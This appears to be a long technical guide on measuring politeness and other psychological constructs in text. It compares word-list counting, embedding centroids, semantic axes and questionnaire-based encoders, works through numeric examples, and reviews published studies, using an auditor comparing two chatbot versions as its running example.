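| "Can" or "will" | "Can/Will you" | 0.09 |
| Direct question | "What is your native language?" | −0.27 |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 |
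| Stating facts | "In fact you did link" | −0.38 |
| Direct start | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 |

A word list that counts "please" as polite misclassifies "Please stop wasting my time". An opening "please" usually introduces an order, and the researchers suggest that it can seem insincere there. Inside a sentence, "please" often follows "could you", which is already polite, so the average politeness scores for the two positions don't isolate the effect of the word. The evidence for the opening "please" is also weaker than for most of the other strategies, and requests that began with it were not significantly rarer than average among the most polite quarter of requests.

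The raters all lived in the United States, and they often disagreed about ordinary requests. On Wikipedia, all five agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite for 62% of the least polite quarter and 51% of the most polite quarter, but for under 10% of the requests in between. Some of the disagreement may reflect social differences between raters, such as gender. Aljanaideh's *Gender and Politeness Perception* proposes a method for finding wordings that men and women rate differently.

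#### Moving between sites

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter. One learned a weight for each word, and the other also used the politeness strategies. Random guessing would be right half the time. The last column shows how often the average of three new raters matched the original verdict.

| Trained on | Tested on | Words | Words and strategies | People |
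|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 79.8% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| Stack Exchange | Wikipedia | 72.2% | 75.4% | 86.7% |
| Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange | 74.5% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| Wikipedia | Stack Exchange | 64.2% | 67.5% | 80.9% |

Even with the researchers' strategies, a classifier trained on one site loses 8 to 11 points of accuracy when tested on the other, although both sites host written requests in English between strangers. The strategies do raise accuracy by three or four points in every row of the results, and the researchers conclude that the strategies generalise well to new domains. The test leaves out the middle half of the requests, where even people rarely agree, so accuracy on all requests would be lower.

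Aljanaideh (2025), in *Speech Act Patterns for Improving Generalizability of Explainable Politeness Detection Models*, also trained classifiers on Wikipedia requests and tested them on both Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. A classifier using only the politeness strategies was 78.8% accurate on Wikipedia and 60.3% on Stack Exchange. BERT, a 2018 language model that reads words in context, scored 89.1% and 75.5%. Reading context raised accuracy on both sites, but accuracy still fell on Stack Exchange, partly because the requests there are harder to classify.

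Word lists are harder to use across languages because someone has to translate them. *TyDiP* (Srinivasan and Choi, 2022) collected politeness ratings for 500 Wikipedia requests in each of nine languages, including Hindi, Korean and Russian, and automatically translated the English word lists for 15 politeness strategies. Most strategies had a fairly consistent effect across languages. "Please" was associated with politeness in every language except Spanish, though a translation error could explain the exception. But the automatic translation produced counterparts for only about 60% to 70% of the words, and it was unreliable for words with several senses.

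### Drift, and writers who know the list

Loughran and McDonald's worry that managers would avoid the words on their lists proved reasonable, although the change took a different form. Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, tracked the words on the 2011 lists in annual reports and financial news from 1997 to 2018, and in managers' answers on earnings calls from 2003.

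They trained separate word embeddings for each year and each kind of text. A negative word's intensity was its cosine similarity to the centroid of the negative words minus its similarity to the centroid of the positive words. If managers began to surround a negative word with reassuring language, its vector would move towards the positive words and its intensity would fall.

The negative words were less intense in annual reports than in either earnings calls or news. The positive words showed no such difference. Zheng and colleagues suggest that managers choose their words carefully in annual reports but have less opportunity to do so when answering questions live.

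The share of negative words in annual reports was 85% higher in 2018 than in 1997, while the share of sentences that mixed positive and negative words had roughly doubled. Counting negative words would therefore make reports seem much gloomier over time, even though each negative word had become a weaker sign of bad news.

Zheng and colleagues also found that intensity was lower after the list was published in 2011, and that it fell more for words also on the Harvard list. Both findings fit the idea that managers adapt to published lists. However, they found a similar change after 2002, when a new law made companies disclose more about their risks. A gradual decline would also produce a before-and-after difference at almost any date. They inferred the loss of intensity from neighbouring words and did not ask readers whether the negative words had become milder.

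Anyone who tunes a chatbot to score well on a published politeness list could cause the same problem much faster.

### Deleting and adding words

The simplest fix is to delete ambiguous words. Schwartz and colleagues automated this with two frequencies: how often a word appears as its most common part of speech, and how often that part of speech has its most common meaning. They multiplied the two and squared the result, because both the list's makers and the writer need to have meant the word in its most common meaning. A word with frequencies of 0.8 and 0.75 scores 0.36.

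Keeping only the words that scored above 0.5 raised precision from 70.4% to 77.3% but left only 471 of the 1,000 matches. By these figures, the filter removed about 190 wrong matches and 340 right ones. Losing about half of the correct matches may be acceptable with millions of posts, but not for an auditor with a few thousand short replies. A stricter threshold of 0.9 left 237 matches and did not improve precision further.

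Deleting a few very common words from a word list can reverse a correlation. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets with survey answers from 1,208 US counties. People reported slightly less happiness in counties where tweets used more of LIWC's positive words (r = −0.13). Three words, "lol", "love" and "good", made up about a quarter of the matches, and people used them more in poorer and less happy counties. Without them the correlation was +0.13.

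This changed the sign, but 0.13 is still very weak. The researchers also chose the words after seeing how they correlated with well-being, so the gain might be smaller on new data. *Dashboard of Sentiment in Austrian Social Media During COVID-19* followed their example and removed the terms most likely to bias its German LIWC scores.

Deleting words from a list doesn't help when the list lacks expressions it needs. Someone has to add them, as Loughran and McDonald did with "felony" and "litigation".

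Scores from an edited LIWC list can't be compared directly with published LIWC scores, although anyone who still has the older texts can easily score them again. A more serious problem arises if an auditor edits the list for only one side of a comparison. Suppose the new version of a chatbot often writes "happy to help" and the auditor adds that phrase, but doesn't look for polite phrases the old version often used. The new version's score rises because of the edit, whether or not readers find it more polite.

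Loughran and McDonald's weights have a similar drawback because they depend on the whole collection. If the auditor adds a third chatbot's replies, the weights change, and so do the first two chatbots' scores.

### Scoring phrases

Scoring phrases instead of single words addresses pragmatic shift directly. An auditor could count "could you please" but not a "please" that opens a sentence. However, a phrase occurs less often than the words in it, so the measure needs more text or many more entries.

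Grammar also varies between languages. Srinivasan and Choi left out five of the twenty English strategies because finding them requires analyzing the sentence's grammar. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo (2020)* notes that some of the Stanford features don't apply to other languages and offers a politeness list designed for both English and Mandarin.

Crowley and Wong (2021) used phrases to check Loughran and McDonald's word lists in a preliminary draft, *Understanding Sentiment Through Context*. They split the section of 10-Ks where managers discuss results into short statements, such as "company's earnings increased by 5%", and used a program to group them by meaning into 131 clusters. They read samples and judged that 31 clusters should contain negative sentiment, but only 14 of those were associated with higher scores on the negative list.

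They then tested how the sentiment in each cluster related to share returns. Positive and negative words had the expected associations in 13 clusters and the opposite associations in 12. Some of these results could be due to chance, given the number of clusters tested, but they suggest that even a word list made for finance works only in some financial contexts.

The processing took about two weeks on a desktop computer, and the researchers estimated that full filings would take four months. Faster hardware has presumably shortened that time, but results are still less comparable across collections of filings, because each collection would produce different clusters.

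### Telling senses apart

A program can also use the surrounding words to decide which sense of a word the writer intended, and count the word only when that sense is relevant. This corrects the errors caused by polysemy without discarding the correct matches.

Aljanaideh tested a version of this idea that groups each word's occurrences by context, so that "please" in an order and "please" in a question can have different weights. Compared with ordinary words and strategies, the groups raised accuracy on Wikipedia by one or two points. On Stack Exchange, accuracy fell by four points with one type of classifier and rose by one with another. The groups came from Wikipedia and probably reflected, in part, how Wikipedia editors write.

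Grouping phrases by purpose helped more. Aljanaideh had GPT-4 mark the parts of each request that thank, apologise, hedge and so on, so "I am sorry" and "apologies" could fall into one group although they share no words. Adding these groups to the word-based features raised the best accuracy on Stack Exchange from 67.2% to 71.3%. But GPT-4 was right on only 83 of the 100 labels Aljanaideh checked, and its labels can vary between runs. Scores are comparable only if the auditor uses the same model and settings throughout, and they can't be checked by counting words.

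### Learning the list from the target texts

The last repair is to collect human ratings or survey answers for the target texts and let a program learn which words are associated with the construct. This can address all four failures, as long as the training texts contain examples of them.

Jaidka and colleagues trained such a model on tweets and survey answers from US counties. Its predictions correlated with the survey measures at between 0.51 and 0.64, far above the correlations for the word lists. Models trained on tweets from 2012 and 2013 were only slightly less accurate at predicting well-being in 2015 and 2016, so drift was not a serious problem over those few years.

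However, a program will learn anything that predicts the ratings. Most of the associations between language and well-being shrank considerably once the researchers controlled for income and education, so a learned list may pick out prosperous counties, partly by their talk about work, as well as happy ones. Learned weights can also lose accuracy in a new setting, as the Stanford classifiers' weights did when they were applied to a different site.

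Zheng and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the words on the 2011 list but updates their intensities every year. Only the high-intensity negative words were significantly associated with share returns, later earnings and fraud. But with yearly updates, identical reports from 1997 and 2018 can score differently. That difference is valid only if readers' understanding of the words has changed in the same way, and testing this would require ratings from readers.

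An auditor comparing two chatbot versions can avoid much of this problem by learning one word list from rated replies from both versions, then scoring both with the same weights. The scores are then comparable if the list is about equally accurate on both versions.

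## How does an embedding centroid score a text, and does it beat counting words?

Even a carefully edited word list gives a chatbot no credit for "We appreciate your patience" unless the list includes "appreciate" or "patience". An embedding centroid can give credit for both words because their vectors lie near those of "thanks" and "sorry".

The standard method is Distributed Dictionary Representations (DDR), which Garten, Hoover and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Dictionaries and distributions*. DDR uses the entries in a word list as seed words.

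1. Average the embeddings of the seed words to get the centroid **c**.
2. Average the embeddings of the words in the text to get the text vector **t**.
3. Take the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (**c** · **t**) / (‖**c**‖ ‖**t**‖)

The dot product **c** · **t** multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the products, and ‖**c**‖ is the length of **c**. The score runs from −1 to 1.

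Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose "please" is at (4, 1), "thanks" at (5, 2) and "sorry" at (3, 3). Their centroid is (4, 2). In "We appreciate your patience", the program skips "we" and "your" as too common to matter, and finds "appreciate" at (4, 2) and "patience" at (0, 4). The text vector is (2, 3), and the score is

(4×2 + 2×3) / (√20 × √13) = 14 / 16.1 = 0.87

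The table adds an off-topic sentence and the earlier rude reply, with invented vectors for their words. The last column is for a variant explained below.

| Text | Text vector | Word list | Centroid | Axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We appreciate your patience." | (2, 3) | 0 | 0.87 | 2 |
| "The train leaves at noon." | (0, 4) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| "Please stop wasting my time." | (−0.5, 2.5) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.5 |

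The centroid ranks the three texts sensibly, while the word list ranks the rude one first. But the centroid does so only because "stop" and "wasting" happen to lie far from the seed words. Like a word list, it ignores word order and can't distinguish between a word's senses.

The train sentence has a cosine of 0.45, although it has nothing to do with politeness. The auditor can't interpret that score without knowing what ordinary texts score, whereas a word count of zero means that nothing matched.

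### Short lists and long lists

Someone who builds a word list for counting has a reason to include doubtful words, because leaving a word out can mean missing relevant texts. Garten and colleagues argue that DDR removes this pressure because the list can be limited to the words that express the construct most clearly, while the embeddings supply the coverage. They tested the method on two real-world tasks and then studied how list size affects performance. They conclude that DDR and word counts complement each other and suit different uses.

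Adding a word to the list affects the two methods differently. Suppose the auditor in the example above adds "wait", because polite replies often thank people for waiting, and its vector is (0, 6). In a word count, this changes the scores only of texts that contain "wait". In DDR, it moves the centroid from (4, 2) to (3, 3), which changes the score of every text. The train sentence rises from 0.45 to 0.71 even though it doesn't contain "wait".

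Researchers have since applied DDR to moral rhetoric, political trends and empathy. Some replace the word averages with vectors from a newer type of model. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) does this to score stories that language models wrote while imitating particular people.

### Measuring between two opposites

A semantic axis needs a second set of seed words for the opposite of the construct. The program computes a centroid for each set, subtracts one from the other and scales the result to length 1:

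**a** = (**c**₊ − **c**₋) / ‖**c**₊ − **c**₋‖

The score is then **t** · **a**, which is how far the text vector extends along the axis.

If the rude seeds are "stupid" at (−5, 1) and "useless" at (−3, 3), their centroid is (−4, 2). Subtracting it from the polite centroid gives (8, 0), which scales to the axis (1, 0). The train sentence now scores 0, and the rude reply scores below 0. The train sentence had looked mildly polite only because of its second coordinate, which the subtraction removed because both centroids have the same value there. These invented numbers cancel exactly, but in a real embedding the subtraction removes only what the two sets of seeds share.

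An axis therefore corrects for similarity that comes from something other than the construct, such as the general style of customer-service talk, but the auditor has to choose an opposite for the construct. Politeness could be opposed to insults or to brusqueness, and "Refund sent." would score differently on those two axes.

### Questionnaire items instead of seed words

Contextualized Construct Representation (CCR) replaces both kinds of word average. Psychologists have thousands of tested questionnaires, which consist of sentences such as "I am so sad and unhappy that I can't stand it". CCR passes each item, and the text as a whole, through a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a passage into one vector and takes word order and context into account. The score is the average cosine between the text and the items:

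score = (1/k) × [cos(**t**, **q**₁) + … + cos(**t**, **q**ₖ)]

where **q**₁ to **q**ₖ are the vectors of the k items. Some researchers take a single cosine with the centroid of the items instead. If all the item vectors have the same length, the two versions differ only by a constant factor and rank texts identically.

CCR should correct the errors that come from word order and multiple senses, at least as far as the encoder captures them. The auditor also doesn't have to invent a word list. But a text can resemble the questionnaire items in style, because it also consists of short first-person statements. *From prediction to measurement*, an unfinished draft by Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues, uses a correction that Teitelbaum and Simchon proposed in 2025. The correction subtracts the centroid of items that describe the absence of the construct, such as not feeling sad. This makes a semantic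 axis out of sentences, and the questionnaire style should cancel just as the second coordinate did.

An auditor can score a long text by encoding it whole, averaging the scores of its sentences, or keeping only the highest sentence score. The last option suits a construct like gratitude, where one sentence is enough to show it, but it favours long texts because more sentences give more chances of a high score.

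### Coverage and agreement on a fitness app

A study comparing embeddings with word counting should give both methods the same words. Deng and Li (2026) did this in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, using posts from Keep, a Chinese fitness app. They trained 200-dimensional word embeddings on the app's text and built semantic axes for seven constructs, including goal commitment, goal specificity and physiological state. Three digital health specialists vetted the seed words and kept 232. The goal-specificity axis, for example, runs from vague hopes such as "look better" to measurable quantities such as "kg" and "heart rate".

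For two of the constructs, the same specialists also rated posts. The word-list score used the same seed words:

(positive matches − negative matches) / (positive matches + negative matches + 1)

The agreement figures below are Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the posts. The fourth column is not from the study; the next paragraphs explain it.

| Construct | Posts with a listed word | Word list | Most a list with that coverage could reach | Semantic axis |
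|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal specificity (518 posts) | 32.4% | 0.73 | about 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Physiological state (536 posts) | 9.7% | 0.16 | about 0.51 | 0.85 |

The axis scored every post, and its scores agreed closely with the raters' scores. The word list matched only 52 of the 536 posts about physical state, and its correlation with the ratings was very weak.

The second comparison mixes up coverage and validity. Over 52 posts, a correlation of 0.16 would not be significant (p ≈ 0.25), but Deng and Li report p < 0.001. They must have included the 484 posts without a match, which their formula scores as 0. A measure that gives most posts the same score can't rank them well overall, however well it ranks the rest. If a fraction u of the posts are tied and the raters' scores have no ties, the highest possible correlation is roughly √(1 − u³), which gives the figures in the fourth column.

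On goal specificity, the word list came fairly close to its ceiling, so missing words could explain most of its disadvantage there. On physiological state, it fell far short of its ceiling, so it probably also mis-scored many of the posts it did match. Comparing the two methods on only those 52 posts would test this, though with a wide margin of error.

The word list was also a weak baseline. It had about 33 words per construct, chosen to mark the two ends of an axis, and a list made for counting words would have been longer. Deng and Li acknowledge that it doesn't represent word lists in general.

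Higher coverage is a gain if the extra scores are right, and for these posts they mostly were. But the researchers had selected posts that contained a measurable goal or described a bodily or emotional state, so the test shows only that the axis can rank relevant posts. It didn't check how the axis scores irrelevant posts, such as one about a new pair of shoes, yet Deng and Li went on to score about 2.7 million weekly collections of posts. An axis built on words like "heart rate" would presumably also give a high specificity score to someone who reports a workout and mentions no goal.

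The other five constructs have no human ratings, and their scores give reason for doubt. In the theory the study follows, self-efficacy (the belief that one can succeed at something) has four sources, and the scores for these correlated at between 0.79 and 0.96. The highest correlation was between "mastery experience", whose axis runs from failure to success, and "social persuasion", whose axis runs from mockery to praise. These should be distinct, since people can succeed without being praised. Both axes may just measure how positive the text is.

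Zero is not a neutral point on these axes. The lowest mastery score was 1.07 after the researchers capped extreme scores, so nearly every text fell on the "success" side.

Deng and Li also report that the scores predict later exercise in ways the theories can explain, after controlling for stable differences between users and other factors. The raw correlations between the scores and weekly exercise time were all between −0.08 and 0.

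### Tests of questionnaire scoring

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Dead Minds*, report that CCR had already outperformed both word lists and DDR on constructs including religiosity, moral values and individualism. They then adapted CCR to classical Chinese and scored 4,308 paragraphs for collectivism, individualism and the strictness or looseness of social norms. Scores from the best CCR model correlated at 0.30 with the criterion, compared with 0.24 for the best version of DDR and 0.27 for GPT-4.

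The criterion was the similarity between each paragraph's title and the DDR word list, computed with word embeddings, so no one had read the paragraphs to produce it. Using DDR's own word list could favour DDR, but Chen and colleagues had also trained the CCR encoders on similarities between titles, which DDR and GPT-4 had no chance to learn from. The ranking of the three methods is therefore weak evidence about which one measures collectivism best.

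Chen and colleagues' second test compared CCR scores with an independent record of political positions. In the 11th century, the statesman Wang Anshi pushed through reforms that divided Chinese officials, and a modern researcher has recorded where the officials stood. Chen and colleagues averaged CCR scores over each official's surviving writings. Officials who scored higher on traditionalism supported the reforms less (ρ = −0.44 for the 56 with a graded measure of support, and −0.28 for 108 sorted into opponents, neutrals and supporters). Scores for respect for authority gave almost the same results, so the test can't show that the two scores measure different things. It also doesn't show that CCR works better than counting words, because Chen and colleagues did not run DDR or a word list on the officials' writings.

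Mutaf, Ylandilolu and Atari (2026), in *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers*, had three coders trained in Ottoman history judge whether each of 440 court records from Istanbul expressed honour, individualism or collectivism. They also translated questionnaire items into Ottoman Turkish and wrote five sentences agreeing with each item and five opposing it. A record's score was its average similarity to the agreeing sentences minus its average similarity to the opposing ones.

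The table gives AUROC for some of the encoders. The language model Qwen answered yes or no, so the table gives its balanced accuracy, which equals AUROC for a yes-or-no measure.

| Method | Honour | Individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, a general Turkish model | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| BERTurk adapted to court records | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| XLM-RoBERTa adapted to court records | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
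| Qwen 3.8 27B, no examples | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, with examples | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

No method is always best, and some encoders do worse than guessing. With the general BERTurk model, for example, records that express honour tend to score lower on honour than records that don't.

The adapted encoders did worst on individualism, the construct the coders agreed on most (Krippendorff's alpha 0.71). On collectivism, where the encoders look better, alpha was only 0.17. One coder found collectivism in 205 of the records, and the other two found it in 29 and 73. An AUROC of 0.73 is hard to interpret when it is measured against the majority vote of coders who disagreed this much.

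Questionnaires may also define individualism differently from the coders, who found it in 84% of the records. The coders' codebook drew its examples from the records, which could explain why Qwen improved from 0.51 to 0.83 once its prompt included examples. An encoder that compares records with modern questionnaire items gets no information about how the coders defined individualism.

A classifier using the adapted BERTurk encoder sorted questionnaire items and their paraphrases into the three constructs with 90% accuracy, but the encoder was barely better than guessing at finding individualism in the records. Similarly, an encoder's ability to tell polite example sentences from rude ones would be poor evidence that it can score a chatbot's replies.

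CCR has done better with depression, which people often describe in words close to a questionnaire's. Plank and colleagues tested it on 601 German outpatients, 500 online participants and 80 Reddit users, and report that its scores tracked depression questionnaires across these settings. They compared it with models trained to predict questionnaire answers from text, which transferred well to new settings only if they were trained on people's descriptions of their depression. The researchers warn that CCR may miss expressions no questionnaire would contain, such as the euphemisms people use to get past content filters.

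CCR also makes one common check on questionnaires nearly worthless. If people who agree with one item on a scale tend to agree with the others, psychologists take this as a sign that the items measure the same thing. In CCR, items with similar wording have similar vectors, so any text will score similarly on them. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) points to near-identical questions about sleep in a depression questionnaire and a trauma questionnaire. Speech that scores high on one will score high on the other, whatever the speaker feels. If an auditor writes ten similar items about politeness, the agreement between their scores will show only that the items are similar.

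### How much room there is above word lists

*From Lexicons to Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Kitchens and colleagues, *Information Systems Research*) compared word lists with three kinds of model. It tested them on tweets that trained annotators had labelled for resilience, sentences from earnings calls labelled for empathy, and financial news labelled for tone. The figures are AUROC scores.

| Method | Resilience | Empathy | Tone |
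|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 0.72 | 0.66 and 0.67 | 0.72 |
| LSTM, an older neural network trained on labelled texts | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| BERT, trained further on labelled texts | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.95 | 0.94 | over 0.999 |

The list in the last column is the one Loughran and McDonald made for finance, so even a specialised list on suitable material was far behind. The study did not test any centroid or semantic axis. BERT represents texts as embeddings, but it learned from labels which features matter, whereas a centroid has only its seed words or items. The results therefore show that a method can do much better than word lists, but not how well a centroid would do.

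The gap was smaller when the target was a trait of the writer. On healthcare texts, a version of LIWC improved with machine learning reached 0.67 for the writer's anxiety, compared with 0.73 for BERT and 0.72 for GPT-4o. For trust, the figures were 0.67, 0.85 and 0.84. Some of what a questionnaire measures is probably not in people's text, so no method of scoring the text can recover it.

Mousavi and colleagues also checked whether accuracy depended on how typical a text was. They sorted the texts into four groups by similarity to the average text and computed AUROC in each. For empathy, the LIWC-based measure averaged 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.19 across the groups, while GPT-4o averaged 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Variation as large as the LIWC-based measure's could distort a comparison between two chatbots if one had a more unusual style.

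Human ratings can have a similar weakness. In a separate experiment, 571 people with little training labelled some of the same texts, and those with higher emotional intelligence agreed less with the experts about empathy. From the phrases these people highlighted, the researchers found that many had mistaken apologies and expressions of gratitude for empathy. A word list makes the same mistake, and a list or centroid tested against such ratings would look better than it is.

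Price is no longer a good reason to choose a simple measure over a language model, since Mousavi and colleagues paid $3.35 to have GPT-4o label 3,000 items, compared with about $300 for human labels. Stability is now a better reason to choose a centroid. Deng and Li point out that a language model's scores can change with an update or with the prompt, as Qwen's did on the Ottoman records, whereas fixed word embeddings and a fixed set of seed words always give a text the same score.

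## What besides the concept moves an embedding-centroid score?

Even when scores for a concept such as politeness are stable, they can differ between texts for reasons unrelated to that concept. The seed words may be badly chosen, or a vector may blend several meanings. Word frequency and text length can also affect scores, and the centroid may reflect the subject of its examples.

### Seed words

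In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers that measured social bias in text, and traced where the seeds came from. Some papers drew on several sources.

| Source of the seeds | Papers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the texts under study | 7 | Unsuitable words slip in unless someone checks |
| Re-used from earlier bias research | 7 | Words may differ in meaning or frequency in the new texts |
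| Borrowed from psychology and other social sciences | 6 | Researchers trust the earlier validation and skip their own |
| Picked by hand | 5 | The researchers' own biases |
| Adapted from existing word lists | 3 | Validation may not carry over to a new domain |
| Crowdsourced | 2 | Popular stereotypes |
| Taken from census and similar records | 2 | Mostly American categories and names |

Some word sets contain part of the association they are meant to help detect. One set for domestic work includes "mom", so if a study used it to test whether texts associate women with housework, the result would partly reflect the choice of words in the set. Similarly, a set for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled".

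Antoniak and Mimno then trained embeddings on *New York Times* articles, Wikipedia articles and Goodreads book reviews. In one case study, they imagined a scholar asking whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history and biography. They took six published seed sets for "female" and measured how close each was to the average vector of some unpleasant words. One set begins "woman, women, she, her", another "lady, nun, heroine, actress", and another "baker, counselor, nanny". The six sets gave similar results for romance reviews but very different ones for history and biography. The scholar could therefore find a clear difference between the genres or none at all, depending on which seed set they used.

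Seeds can also fail because the two sets that define an axis are too similar. Two published sets of surnames, meant to represent Black and White Americans, both include "Harris" and "Robinson". The axis built from them barely separated the two sets, scoring 0.05 on a scale where 1 is the widest separation.

van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, reimplemented the analysis because the original code was not public. They confirmed that the "female" sets disagree and that similar seed sets make weak axes. They couldn't match the published vocabulary sizes, and some of their word rankings differed, but neither difference affects the main conclusion.

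Enlarging a seed set can change how separated two groups appear. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used a longer list of first names and found male and female names much less separated than previous results had suggested.

An auditor can test for this problem by having several people write politeness seeds independently and scoring both chatbot versions with each set. As with word lists, the auditor should choose all the sets before scoring and report every result. If the new version is politer under three sets and ruder under two, the auditor hasn't found a difference.

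### Mixed senses and negation

A word's static vector is roughly an average over all its uses. Suppose an auditor adds "kind" to the seeds used earlier, whose centroid was at (4, 2). In the sense of "considerate", the word would lie at (5, 1), and in the sense of "type" at (0, 4). If 80% of its uses mean "type", its single vector is

0.2 × (5, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 4) = (1, 3.4)

If "kind" has a single vector for both of its senses, its cosine with the centroid is 0.68 in both "You are very kind" and "What kind of printer do you have?" A separate vector for each sense would have given 0.96 in the first sentence and 0.45 in the second.

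Contextual encoders compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the text around it. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) examined the early encoders ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 and found that, on average, the best single vector for a word explained less than 5% of the variation among its contextual vectors.

Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the most variable vectors, although they have few distinct meanings, so differences in sense don't fully explain that variation. Ethayarajh concludes that it comes from the variety of contexts in which a word appears. The vector for "thanks" in a reply about a refund probably carries some information about refunds too.

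Averaging word vectors over a text discards much of the information that context added to them. With static vectors, averaging also loses nearly all the effect of "not". For example, if the vector for "sorry" is (3, 3) and the vector for "not" is (0, 2), "sorry" has a cosine of 0.95 with the politeness centroid and "not sorry" has a cosine of 0.84. Many programs leave out "not" because it is considered too common to matter, which gives the two phrases the same score.

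*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) tested whether sentence encoders respond more to negation than to an added article. The researchers inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" at random places in Dutch and English texts. If an encoder represents meaning, "not" should move the vector further. For each type of insertion, the researchers measured how similar the altered texts were to the originals. They then calculated how much the two distributions of similarity overlapped, from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical).

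| Encoder | Dutch job skills | Dutch web text, short | Dutch web text, all lengths | English survey questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP, a Dutch model | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| LaBSE, multilingual | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| TF-IDF, weighted word counts | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| FastText, Dutch word vectors | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

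GroNLP separates the two almost perfectly on short Dutch phrases, but much less well on longer text, where one word is a smaller part of the whole. In the FastText embeddings of the job skills, the negated phrases were closer to the originals than the phrases with an extra article were.

The test has some weaknesses. Random insertion often produces ungrammatical sentences. MPNet gave some nearly identical sentences a similarity close to −1, which is odd for a model used to compare sentences, so the way the researchers ran it may be partly responsible. TF-IDF, which only counts words and gives rare ones more weight, beat two of the neural encoders on job skills, where "not" is presumably rarer than "the". A low overlap therefore shows that "not" moves the vector, but doesn't show whether the vector moves in the right direction.

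An auditor can run a more direct test by writing pairs such as "I'm happy to refund you" and "I'm not happy to refund you" and checking whether the second scores lower, both alone and inside a full-length reply.

### Word frequency

An embedding also encodes how common a word is. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) describes how words of similar frequency lie closer together in static embeddings than their meanings warrant. People use positive words more often than negative ones, so a word can look positive just because it is common.

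van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found a striking case. They used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas and adjusted an embedding to each area. They then scored each area with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), a standard measure of bias. Here it measured how much closer typically Black names were to unpleasant words, and typically White names to pleasant ones.

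The scores correlated at 0.23 with residents' average result on a reaction-time test of implicit racial bias. Controlling for poverty, education, population and region barely changed this (0.22). But when the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to White names, the association fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. The same happened with four other measures of prejudice and segregation. In areas with few Black residents, Black names are rare in tweets, and rare words end up closer to unpleasant words in the embedding space.

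An early warning was that three of the five original correlations had the wrong sign. Areas with more racial resentment in surveys had less bias in their embeddings. The embedding score added nothing detectable to a count of names, but this doesn't prove that the tweets were free of bias.

A politeness axis could fail in the same way. If the polite seeds are everyday words and the rude seeds are unusual insults, the axis partly measures how common words are, and a chatbot that switches to more common words will score as more polite.

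Contextual vectors have a different frequency problem, which is that cosine can understate the similarity between two uses of a common word. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, took pairs of sentences that share a word and counted the two uses as having the same meaning if the cosine between their BERT vectors was above a cut-off. Among the most frequent words, experts judged that 54% of the pairs had the same meaning, but only 25% passed the cut-off. The effect remained after controls for the number of senses. BERT's vectors for a frequent word are spread over a larger region, so two uses with the same meaning can lie further apart.

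Simple corrections for word frequency don't help much. When Zhou and colleagues added frequency to a model that predicts human similarity ratings, the variation it explained rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%. The survey *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a more promising remedy, rescaling each word's vector length by its frequency. Both findings concern individual words, and Zhou and colleagues tested only BERT, so frequency may have a smaller effect on whole replies in a current sentence encoder. The easiest precaution is to choose seed words of similar frequency for both ends of the axis, then check whether the scores correlate with a reply's average word frequency.

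### A shared offset and a few dominant dimensions

In many embeddings, every vector contains a large shared part, so all the vectors lie in a narrow cone. This makes cosines harder to interpret than when vectors point in all directions and unrelated texts score about 0.

In this invented example, the first coordinate is politeness, the second is an unrelated subject, and the third is an offset of 3 that every text shares. The politeness centroid is at (1, 0, 3).

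| Reply | Vector | Cosine with the centroid | After subtracting the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | (1, 0, 3) | 1.00 | 1 |
| Unrelated | (0, 1, 3) | 0.90 | 0 |
| Rude | (−1, 0, 3) | 0.80 | −1 |
| Very polite | (3, 0, 3) | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unrelated and bland | (0, 0.2, 3) | 0.95 | 0 |

The first three replies are in the right order, but their scores all fall between 0.80 and 1. An auditor who sees a cosine of 0.80 might call the rude reply fairly polite. The problem is worse in the last two rows, where the very polite reply scores below the bland one because the offset makes up a smaller share of its vector.

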